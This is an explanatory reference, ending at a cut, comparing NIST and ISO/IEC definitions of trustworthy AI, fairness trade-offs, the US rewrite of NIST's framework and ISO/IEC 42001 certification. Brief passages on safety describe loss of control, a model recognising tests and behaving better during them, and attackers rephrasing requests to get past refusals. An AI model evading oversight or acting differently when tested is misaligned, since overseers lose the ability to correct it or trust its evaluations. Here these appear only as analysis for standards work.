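NIST, ISO/IEC and the expert group agree on the first eight rows, although they group the properties differently. Only the expert group lists human oversight and societal well-being as separate requirements. A system that decides benefit claims with no human review could do well on NIST's seven characteristics and still fail the expert group's first requirement. Predictability, authenticity and usability appear by name only in the ISO/IEC texts.

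NIST and ISO/IEC 22989 define explainability differently. NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why". ISO/IEC 22989 uses explainability for "why", and defines it as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in terms that people understand. A developer who supplies a diagram of a model's inner workings has partly met NIST's definition but may not have met ISO's at all.

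Definitions of "robustness" also vary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. TS 5723, which NIST quotes, requires this only under "a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A warehouse robot that stops when a child walks in is no longer performing its task, so it does badly under the ISO/IEC definition but well under NIST's addition.

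The meaning of "transparency" depends on who receives the information. NIST uses the term for information available to people who interact with the system, whether or not they know it. The AI Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems is to ensure that deployers, the organisations that use the system, can interpret its output. A lender could receive an excellent manual from its supplier and never tell applicants that a model had assessed them.

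Even when their meanings are agreed, the characteristics can conflict. NIST notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can then affect decisions about fairness. It recommends balancing the characteristics according to context, but it also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because balancing allows a system to give up some privacy for accuracy, but the same trade may make the system less trustworthy if it is judged by its weakest characteristic.

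### Two meanings of "safe"

In engineering standards, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the common guide for committees that write safety standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. A lift, for example, is safe if whoever set the risk limit judges that accidents are rare enough for their severity.

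For some machinery, that limit is a number. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets four integrity levels for safety functions. For a function in continuous use, level 3 requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) of operation. The AI RMF has no equivalent. NIST takes its definition of "safe" from TS 5723, which says that a system must not put people, property or the environment in danger "under defined conditions". The definition doesn't explicitly allow for acceptable risk, so read literally it would exclude even ordinary products such as cars. Elsewhere, NIST leaves the judgement of acceptable risk to each organisation's own risk tolerance.

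CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-1 widens "harm" to include "interference with fundamental rights" as well as injury and damage to health. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of these. If a model wrongly refuses somebody a loan because of her ethnicity, this is a failure of fairness under NIST's scheme, but the European draft counts it as a harm that safety should prevent. If an automated plant pollutes a lake that no one uses, this is a safety failure under NIST's definition, but under the European one it is a safety failure only if people's health or rights could suffer. A note in the draft distinguishes its sense of safety, protection from harm caused by use of the AI system, from the usual product-safety sense, "absence of unacceptable risk".

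People who work on the most advanced models often use "safety" for two other concerns. One is misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop or correct it. Government documents have begun to discuss these alongside ordinary faults. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, groups attacks on AI systems with harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

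Misuse fits the engineering definition awkwardly because the dangerous system may be working well. A model that gives correct instructions for making a toxin is accurate and reliable, and that is the problem. Safety engineers do consider misuse, but mainly the kind that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as standing on the top step of a ladder. They have traditionally left deliberate attackers to security. An attacker also makes a failure rate hard to interpret. Imagine a model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries 1,000 different phrasings, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, will get through at least once with a probability of

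1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances may be better than this.

Loss of control raises a different difficulty with the phrase "defined conditions". Engineers test a brake under the loads and temperatures it will meet in use, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions. If the model could recognise a test and behave differently during it, the results would reveal little about its behaviour afterwards. Existing standards are still relevant. NIST's approaches to safety include real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, and ISO/IEC 22989 includes controllability, the property that lets a human or another outside agent intervene. The strict ISO/IEC definition of autonomy comes close to describing loss of control, since it involves a system that can change its own goal without oversight. But a committee that wanted to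 require "safe" advanced models would first have to say which of these dangers it meant.

### Three sources of bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. Bias in either sense is not necessarily bad. A medical model that recommends breast screening mainly to women treats the sexes differently for a good reason. This is why NIST writes about managing "harmful" bias rather than removing all bias.

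NIST groups the sources of bias into three categories, described at length in Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A bank's credit model can illustrate all three. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If banks avoided certain neighbourhoods for decades, the people who live there will have shorter credit histories, and a model trained on accurate data will reproduce the disadvantage. Computational and statistical bias comes from data and algorithms, for instance when the training sample contains too few applicants from one group for the model to learn their patterns. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people think when they design or use a system. For example, a loan officer may trust a low score even though the applicant's documents contradict it.

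All three kinds of bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate, and they need different remedies. Collecting more data can correct an unrepresentative sample, but it will not undo decades of lending policy or make the loan officer read the documents. A developer who tests only the model will probably find computational bias and miss much of the rest. NIST also warns that reducing harmful biases does not necessarily make a system fair. For example, its predictions may be balanced between groups even though people with disabilities cannot use it.

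### Why naming fairness does not settle it

Fairness appears on all three general lists of properties, but it has several mathematical definitions that can contradict each other. For example, suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in Group A would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in Group B would. In each group, a model approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves would repay.

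| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| Good payers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Bad payers approved | 10 | 4 |
| Share of good payers approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of bad payers approved | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The bank can truthfully claim equal treatment by two measures, but a critic can point out that a bad payer in Group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in Group B. It is unclear which group has more reason to complain, because an undeserved approval gives someone money but may also leave them with a debt they cannot pay.

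The difference follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, T the share of good payers whom the model approves, and V the share of approvals that are right. Out of each applicant group, a fraction T × p are good payers with approvals. For every right approval there are (1 − V)/V wrong ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by the fraction of bad payers, 1 − p, gives the wrong-approval rate F:

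F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

For Group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for Group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If T and V are the same in both groups but p differs, F must differ too, unless the model approves no bad payers or no good payers.

Suppose a regulator ordered the bank to lower Group A's wrong-approval rate to 5%. If 80% of approvals must still be right, the model can approve only 10 of the group's 50 good payers, and 30 people who would have repaid lose their loans. If the bank instead raised Group B's rate to 20% while still finding 80% of its good payers, it would approve 16 good payers and 16 bad ones, so half of its loans to that group would fail. The model also violates another popular definition of fairness, equal approval rates, because it approves 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B. Approving 50 people in Group B would mean lending to at least 30 who would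 not repay.

Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). She was studying COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

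Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose that a model gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and that the scores are calibrated, so that of all the people in a group with a score of 70%, 70% do repay. The scores in the group then add up to the number of people who repay. If good payers have an average score of g and bad payers an average of b, this means

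p × g + (1 − p) × b = p, and so b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − g)

When good payers have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, bad payers average 0.20 in Group A and 0.05 in Group B, the same gap as before. A calibrated model can give good payers the same average score in both groups, and do the same for bad payers, only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

The conflict these theorems describe can be reduced. A more accurate model shrinks it: with T and V at 95% instead of 80%, the wrong-approval rates fall to 5% and 1.25%. The conflict is also smaller when groups repay at similar rates. If 45 people in Group B would repay instead of 20, its wrong-approval rate in the original example would be about 16%, compared with 20% in Group A. The repayment figures may also be unreliable, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the 20 in Group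 B may partly reflect worse loan terms or other systemic bias. Correcting these problems would reduce the difference in repayment itself, which no adjustment to the model can do.

The choice between definitions of fairness remains. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI, describes several measures of fairness but does not require any of them. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, and that the answer depends on the values at stake. It recommends resolving such trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way. For the bank, that would mean publishing which error rates it had equalised, which it had not, and why. A standard for credit models could specify the measure, but its committee would then be deciding which applicants the model's mistakes would harm.

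## Why is the United States rewriting its framework?

NIST is a federal agency, so a US administration can order it to change the AI RMF. No government can order changes to an ISO standard, because other countries' delegations would have to vote for them. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove three subjects from the framework, and on 9 December 2026 NIST published a draft of its successor.

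NIST also had technical reasons to revise the framework. Version 1.0, from January 2023, mentions generative AI or generative models twice and large language models once. It doesn't mention AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. NIST called the framework a "living document" from the start and expected to review it formally by 2028.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

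The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute's job was to test advanced models and write guidance on their dangers, with help from a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. It still had that name in early 2025. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute invited comments until 15 March 2025 on a second draft of voluntary guidelines for general-purpose models that could be misused to cause serious harm.

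By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order and asked his advisers for a new plan. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that censorship and regulation had too long been justified in the name of national security and would no longer limit innovators. However, CAISI remained responsible for testing models for risks such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

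The consortium dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in eighteen months. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. Researchers measure uplift to find out, for instance, whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, which also concerned the old institute.

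The new names are therefore weak evidence that the government has lost interest in AI's dangers. The administration's AI Action Plan led NIST to hold its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. Afterwards NIST listed further work, including an update to its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, possible new resources for model developers, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. The deletions that the same plan told NIST to make show the change in priorities more clearly.

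### What the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to a notice NIST added to its online copy of the framework, one of the plan's instructions is to revise version 1.0 "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the usual American name for policies meant to bring under-represented groups into an organisation and treat them fairly.

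The instruction appears in a part of the plan about free speech, where the administration argued that AI systems bought by the government should reflect the truth and not a social agenda. An executive order Trump signed the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the founders of the United States. The administration blamed developers for putting DEI ahead of accuracy. Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024 after it made errors of this kind.

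The AI RMF is hard to blame for such errors, though. Its passages on diversity are about who should build and assess a system, and they don't recommend making the output more diverse. Version 1.0 also treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and discusses accuracy under that heading. A generator that draws the wrong people in a historical scene would do badly on accuracy. A developer could perhaps have cited the framework's section on fairness to defend the product, but only by ignoring the section on validity.

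The terms for the other two subjects, "misinformation" and "climate change", do not occur in version 1.0. If the administration's concern was that the framework encouraged companies to censor their users, little in the text supports it.

### How much of version 1.0 is at stake

The effect of the instruction depends on how broadly NIST interprets "references". The table compares a narrow reading, which covers only passages clearly about the three subjects, with a broad one, which also covers related matters.

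| Subject | Where version 1.0 names it | Narrow reading | What a broad reading could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Nowhere | Nothing | Nothing in the Core |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The heading of Govern 3 and a list of experts in an appendix | The heading, Govern 3.1 and part of Map 1.2 | Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias, and five subcategories that mention affected communities |
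| Climate change | Nowhere | Nothing | Measure 2.12 on environmental impact |

The instruction affects two of the Core's 72 subcategories (about 3%) on the narrow reading and could affect nine (one in eight) on the broad reading. Some of those nine would still be useful with a few words removed. Measure 3.3, for example, calls for a way for users and "impacted communities" to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and it could mention only users. But it would then no longer cover people affected by a system they haven't used themselves, which may include someone refused a loan by an automated system.

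In version 1.0, NIST calls for diverse teams, perspectives or input in about a dozen sentences. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about risk. NIST's examples of diversity are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish what a system is for and where people will use it should be demographically diverse and have broad expertise. NIST reasons that diverse teams share their assumptions more openly and so notice more problems. This is plausible, but NIST cites no study for it and does not specify how diverse a team should be or how to check that diversity has helped.

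NIST could remove the demographic part and keep the rest. The Action Plan doesn't object to teams that mix professions, and in the invented hospital from earlier in this reference, a pharmacist would be more likely than a programmer to spot a dangerous dose. But removing the demographic part could still make the hospital's testing worse, because a team with no one who speaks Spanish might not think to test the chatbot on messages in Spanish.

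Another problem is that version 1.0 puts Govern 3.2, which defines people's roles in overseeing AI systems, under the DEI heading, although it has nothing to do with demographics. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would also delete one of the framework's main provisions on human oversight. NIST can easily avoid this by moving Govern 3.2 to another category.

**Fairness.** Measure 2.11 matters more in practice. Suppose that the hospital's 1,000 test messages included 900 in English and 100 in Spanish, and that the 12 serious errors were split equally between the two:

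English: 6/900 ≈ 0.7%

Spanish: 6/100 = 6%

The overall error rate is still 1.2%, but Spanish speakers face nine times the risk of English speakers. Six errors are too few to give a precise rate for Spanish, though a gap this large would justify more testing. Measure 2.11 gives the hospital a reason to look for such gaps. If NIST deleted it, the section on accuracy would still mention breaking results down by "different data segments", but only as something accuracy measurements "may" include, so a hurried team would find it easier to skip.

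Deleting Measure 2.11 could also work against the administration's own aims. A chatbot that gave worse answers to conservatives than to progressives would be treating two groups differently, and this subcategory is the natural place to test for that. Without it, organisations would still be subject to anti-discrimination law, which they are supposed to understand and manage under Govern 1.1. The case for keeping Measure 2.11 is therefore strong even for someone who dislikes DEI programmes.

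Version 1.0 refers to the environment or the planet more than a dozen times, often in lists of things that AI could help or harm. Only three passages deal with the environmental effects of the computing that AI requires. One is Measure 2.12, which covers assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing models. NIST sets no method or limit there, so if it removed the subcategory, companies would lose only a reminder to measure their energy and water use. Under a very broad reading, NIST could also change the framework's definition of "safe", which includes danger to the environment. That would be a mistake, because the definition applies to chemical spills as well as carbon emissions.

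**Misinformation.** A revision would affect NIST's guidance on misinformation mainly through the Generative AI Profile, which the Action Plan's instruction does not name. One of the profile's twelve risks, information integrity, includes the use of AI in large campaigns of false information. The profile's advice on tracing the origin of digital material applies to both political propaganda and scams that clone a relative's voice to ask for money. NIST could keep most of this advice by describing the harm as fraud or impersonation. The profile treats confabulation, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose, as a separate risk, so NIST would not need to change that part.

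Version 1.0 contains little on these subjects. Most of the Core is about inventories, responsibilities, testing, monitoring and plans for failure. Critics who fear that the rewrite will gut the framework and supporters who expect it to remove an ideological programme would therefore both be overestimating how much there is to remove. The important choice is how the rewrite treats fairness, which the Action Plan does not mention by name.

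### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The draft's new title comes instead from Trump, who proposed the term "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake". Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and the resulting order telling US agencies to use the term cites no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

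Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. NIST updated its main page on the subject the next day, but a link there still used the framework's old name, "AI Risk Management Framework".

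The legal definition has not changed with the name. As Stanciuc explains, the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". That definition is in the 2020 law that required NIST to write the framework, and it closely resembles the OECD's 2019 definition. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. His proposal alone would not change the statute, which only Congress can amend.

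The White House argued in the order that the technology's abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers first used the old term. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and the best models of 2026 can do things that few people expected then. But the order's legal definition of super intelligence also covers much weaker systems, and can include a program that filters spam from a federal employee's inbox.

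This could cause confusion, because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a machine that greatly outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Someone who reads a federal document about "SI risk" will have to check whether it concerns such machines or a tool for sorting job applications. ISO and the European Union still use the term "artificial intelligence", so companies that work with both American and international documents will need to remember that the two terms cover roughly the same systems. The new name doesn't change what an organisation has to do, so the hospital would test its chatbot in the same way.

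### The draft SI RMF 2.0

NIST calls the SI RMF 2.0 the successor to version 1.0 and is asking for public comments on it. The illustration published with the announcement names the same four functions as before, so organisations that have arranged their work around them can probably continue to do so. The names alone do not show whether the categories and subcategories under them, or the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, will change.

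The version number suggests a substantial revision. Under the rules in version 1.0, NIST changes the first number only for major revisions, and a smaller one would have produced version 1.1. Removing the passages that name the Action Plan's three subjects would have taken little work, yet the draft came more than sixteen months after the plan. NIST therefore probably changed more than the White House had asked for, although it may have chosen a new number simply because the title changed.

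The same rules call for a table of every change between versions. A complete table would show whether NIST chose the narrow reading or the broad one. The first number in the version also applies to the framework's companion documents, so a final version 2.0 would probably lead to new editions of the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile. The rules on misinformation and environmental impact could matter more in those documents.

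One objection to the rewrite is that the White House decided on the three deletions before NIST asked the public about a draft, although NIST had promised in version 1.0 to update the framework through an open and transparent process to which all stakeholders could contribute. Commenters can still argue about how NIST carries out the deletions. The administration can reply that an elected government is entitled to direct its own agencies, and that version 1.0 also reflected the politics of its time. NIST wrote most of it under President Biden, whose administration promoted DEI across the federal government, and an outcome that "prioritized" DEI in the management of AI risk was unlikely to survive a change of president.

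Both arguments have some merit, and together they suggest a weakness in relying on a government guideline. A company may use the same risk management process for ten years, and the United States will hold at least two presidential elections in that time. If each new administration edits the framework, companies that want stable requirements will have more reason to build on an ISO standard instead.

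Organisations can also keep using version 1.0, since NIST cannot make them remove anything from their own procedures. A bank that finds Measure 2.11 useful can keep testing for bias whether or not the final version 2.0 includes that measure. Its customers and regulators will need to ask which version it follows.

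## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a set of AI requirements that no single government can rewrite. SC 42 wrote this management system standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so a model developer and a dental practice with a booking chatbot can both follow it. ISO (2023) publishes it jointly with IEC. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) contains the full text and is identical to the international version. The standard also became a European standard in March 2026 without changes, although the EU wanted a separate standard to support the AI Act, which mainly addresses product risks.

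Unlike a user of the AI RMF, an organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and an outside auditor can check whether it does. (NIST has matched the framework's outcomes to clauses in a late draft of the standard.)

### Clauses 4 to 10 as a cycle

The first three clauses contain only the scope, references and definitions. The other seven follow a method called plan-do-check-act, according to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*. An organisation decides what to do, does it, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same clause structure, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing system to AI.

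Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning. Under clause 4, the organisation determines its role (developer, supplier or user, for example), its legal obligations and what other people expect of it, and which activities the management system will cover. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The Trump administration told NIST to remove that subject from its own framework. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning authority. Clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and records.

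Most of the substantive requirements are in Clause 6. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and design a risk assessment that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. It must then decide how to treat each risk, and the designated managers must approve any risk that remains. The invented hospital with the chatbot would therefore have to write down how many serious errors it could accept, though it would choose that number itself, as it does under the AI RMF.

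Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and keep control of the relevant services it buys. If a supplier replaced the model behind the chatbot, the hospital would probably have to assess the risks again. It can only do so if the supplier tells it about the change, so the contract should require the supplier to do that.

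Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure and how, audit itself, and report the results to top management, which must review the whole system at planned intervals. Clause 10 covers any "nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement. For example, if an internal audit finds night staff approving the chatbot's drafts without reading them, the hospital must correct this and deal with the consequences, then look for the cause, check whether the same thing is happening on other wards, and later review whether its remedy worked.

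A harmful output is not necessarily a nonconformity. The hospital would need to take corrective action over its six serious errors a week only if they exceeded the limit it had set.

### The Annex A controls

A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its current level. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
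| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let people report adverse impacts |
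| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to the system's intended uses |
| Suppliers, partners and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between them |

An organisation does not have to apply every control in Annex A. It first decides which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not missed any, and adds others if necessary. In a "statement of applicability", it lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The organisation might exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it and no law or contract requires it. The hospital could reasonably leave out several controls on designing AI systems because it bought its chatbot, but a company that trains models would struggle to justify leaving them out.

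Annex B gives guidance on every control, but organisations only have to consider it and do not have to explain why they depart from it. For instance, the guidance on reporting concerns recommends confidential or anonymous channels and protection from reprisals. The control itself requires only a reporting process, so a company could meet it and still require employees to give their names.

The control on verification and validation is the closest thing in Annex A to a safety test. The organisation must define and document its measures and specify criteria for their use. Annex B suggests acceptable error rates as one criterion and recommends evaluating the system against the criteria the organisation has documented. If the system falls short, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies". Under this wording, developers could release a system that failed their own test, provided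 they have a documented way of dealing with the failure.

### Risk to the organisation and impact on other people

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Its notes refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guidance document that explains how to manage AI risks and describes their common sources, such as poor training data or a complex environment. An organisation may use another method, because notes in a standard are not requirements.

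The standard also requires a separate impact assessment, which covers a system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on doing one. The separation matters because the risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives, and a system can harm other people without interfering with those objectives.

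An example from the firm StackAware, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, illustrates the difference. StackAware uses ChatGPT and applied all the Annex A controls. It reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by choosing a version of ChatGPT that does not train on users' inputs. For copyright, it relied on OpenAI's promise to cover some legal claims, which transferred part of the litigation risk to OpenAI. This was sensible for StackAware but does nothing for an author whose work the model might reproduce. An impact assessment should cover that author's interests.

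The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment when it assesses risks, but it does not have to eliminate the impacts or publish the results. It decides which interested parties may see them.

### Who may audit

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body. Bodies that certify management systems of any kind work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls AI management systems a "new certification market", and SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42006 to add requirements for the people who work in that market.

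According to ISO (2025), certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, they can point out an opportunity for improvement but cannot recommend a specific solution. These rules stop certifiers from assessing their own work. The older problem remains that the client chooses and pays the certifier, although the general standard requires certifiers to show that commercial pressure does not compromise their decisions.

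India's accreditation body, NABCB, examines certifiers using a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist requires auditors to have education or training equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. To lead a team, an auditor normally needs experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough until the end of 2027.

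A year of AI experience is probably enough to audit a hospital that uses one chatbot, but it is not much for judging how a leading developer tests its models. The rules partly address this gap by requiring the audit team as a whole to know the relevant technology and risk and impact assessment as described in ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005. Technical experts can also advise the team but may not act as auditors.

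### From application to renewal

The company first proposes a scope, which states the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company therefore should not be able to include a medical chatbot but leave out how it handles dangerous advice. The company may still be able to leave out another product entirely.

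The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors mainly read documents, including the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready for the second. They use what they learn to choose evidence for the second stage, the main audit, in which they check whether people do what the documents describe. At the hospital, they might interview the medical director and trace several entries in the error log through to their corrections.

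Clients may ask to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides arrange access. A certificate therefore does not imply that the auditors examined a model's code or training data.

The auditors classify each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the client has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan to correct it. People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

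Certificates normally last for three years. If the certifier decided to certify the hospital on 1 March 2027, the first surveillance audit would be due by 1 March 2028 and a second in 2029. A renewal audit would be due before the certificate expired in 2030. Certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires.

An AI developer may release several models between two of these audits. Clients must promptly tell the certifier about matters that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's examples include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes. The release of a new model is not among them, and a company might not have to report one if it developed the model under its existing procedures.

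### What the scope covers: AWS and Anthropic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, holds a certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by a US accreditation body. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* page describes the coverage as "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services". The certificate lists those services.

The wording limits what a customer can conclude. If the hospital built its chatbot with an AWS service on the list, the certificate would be evidence about how AWS manages that service, but not about the hospital's instructions to the chatbot, its tests or its staff checks. If the service were not on the list, the certificate would not cover AWS's part either. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", though its certificate may make their own certification easier. For example,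 the hospital could use the certificate as evidence that it had checked its supplier.

AI developers also hold certificates. On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced accredited certification of its AI management system. It called this independent validation of its "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". A certificate can support this kind of claim, which is about the company's processes. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets competence rules for auditors, almost six months after the announcement, so Anthropic's auditors could not have used the final version.

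Outsiders can confirm that a certificate exists. Anthropic has had an entry in a public register since October 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). A certifier must also tell anyone who asks the scope and status of a client's certificate, except in unusual cases such as a security concern. The audit report normally stays confidential. The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability but need not reproduce the statement itself, so a buyer who wants to know which controls a company left out has to ask the company.

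### A certified process and an untested model

Within its scope, an accredited certificate is good evidence that an organisation has an AI policy, people responsible for it, written risk criteria and a procedure for correcting failures. It also means that trained external auditors examined a sample of the evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to judge whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives, so an organisation that does not follow its own policies should not pass.

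The certificate does not show that a particular model passed a safety test. For example, two developers might test whether their models will help a beginner carry out a cyberattack. The first refuses to release a model that helps in more than 1% of attempts, and the second allows up to 20%. Both could receive a certificate if they documented and justified their criteria, ran the tests as planned and dealt with the results. The auditors would review each company's records but would not have to repeat the tests.

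To prevent misunderstandings, the rules for certifiers require each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and they bar clients from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. A sales page that called a model "ISO 42001 certified" would therefore be misleading. Auditors do consider whether the management system helps the client meet its legal obligations, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

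### The case for certifying a process

Many failures involving AI are organisational. Suppose a supplier updates a hospital's chatbot and the error rate doubles. A test certificate for the old version would not help. If the hospital had a working management system, somebody would know about the update, a rule would require a new assessment, and a named person could switch the chatbot off. A product standard could require an off switch, but could not ensure that anyone at the hospital was responsible for using it.

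Danish Standards makes the related argument that the standard provides a way to manage risks across a whole organisation without going into the details of each application. A bank with 200 AI tools might never have a suitable product standard for each one, but it can keep one inventory and one complaints procedure.

A process standard can also remain applicable as technology changes. The requirements published in December 2023 apply unchanged to the AI agents of 2026, because an organisation must reassess its risks when its systems change. If SC 42 had instead set a minimum score for the chatbots of 2023, most current models would probably pass easily, and the score would show little about the dangers of systems that can act on their own.

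However, requirements general enough to last and to fit every model contain little that is specific to any one of them. If neither the company nor its auditors know that a model can recognise tests and behave better during them, the company can go through the whole cycle correctly and miss the problem. A buyer also cannot tell which of two models is safer by comparing the companies' certificates. There is little direct evidence yet that certified companies have fewer AI failures, and most research on the effects of management systems concerns older ISO standards.

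These are good reasons to want product tests as well, but not to abandon process standards, because a test result loses value when the product changes and nobody is responsible for repeating the test. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a scheme that certifies AI products can use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks, and then test the product itself. Combining the two is probably better for high-risk systems, provided that somebody can write a meaningful test.

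### What it costs a small firm

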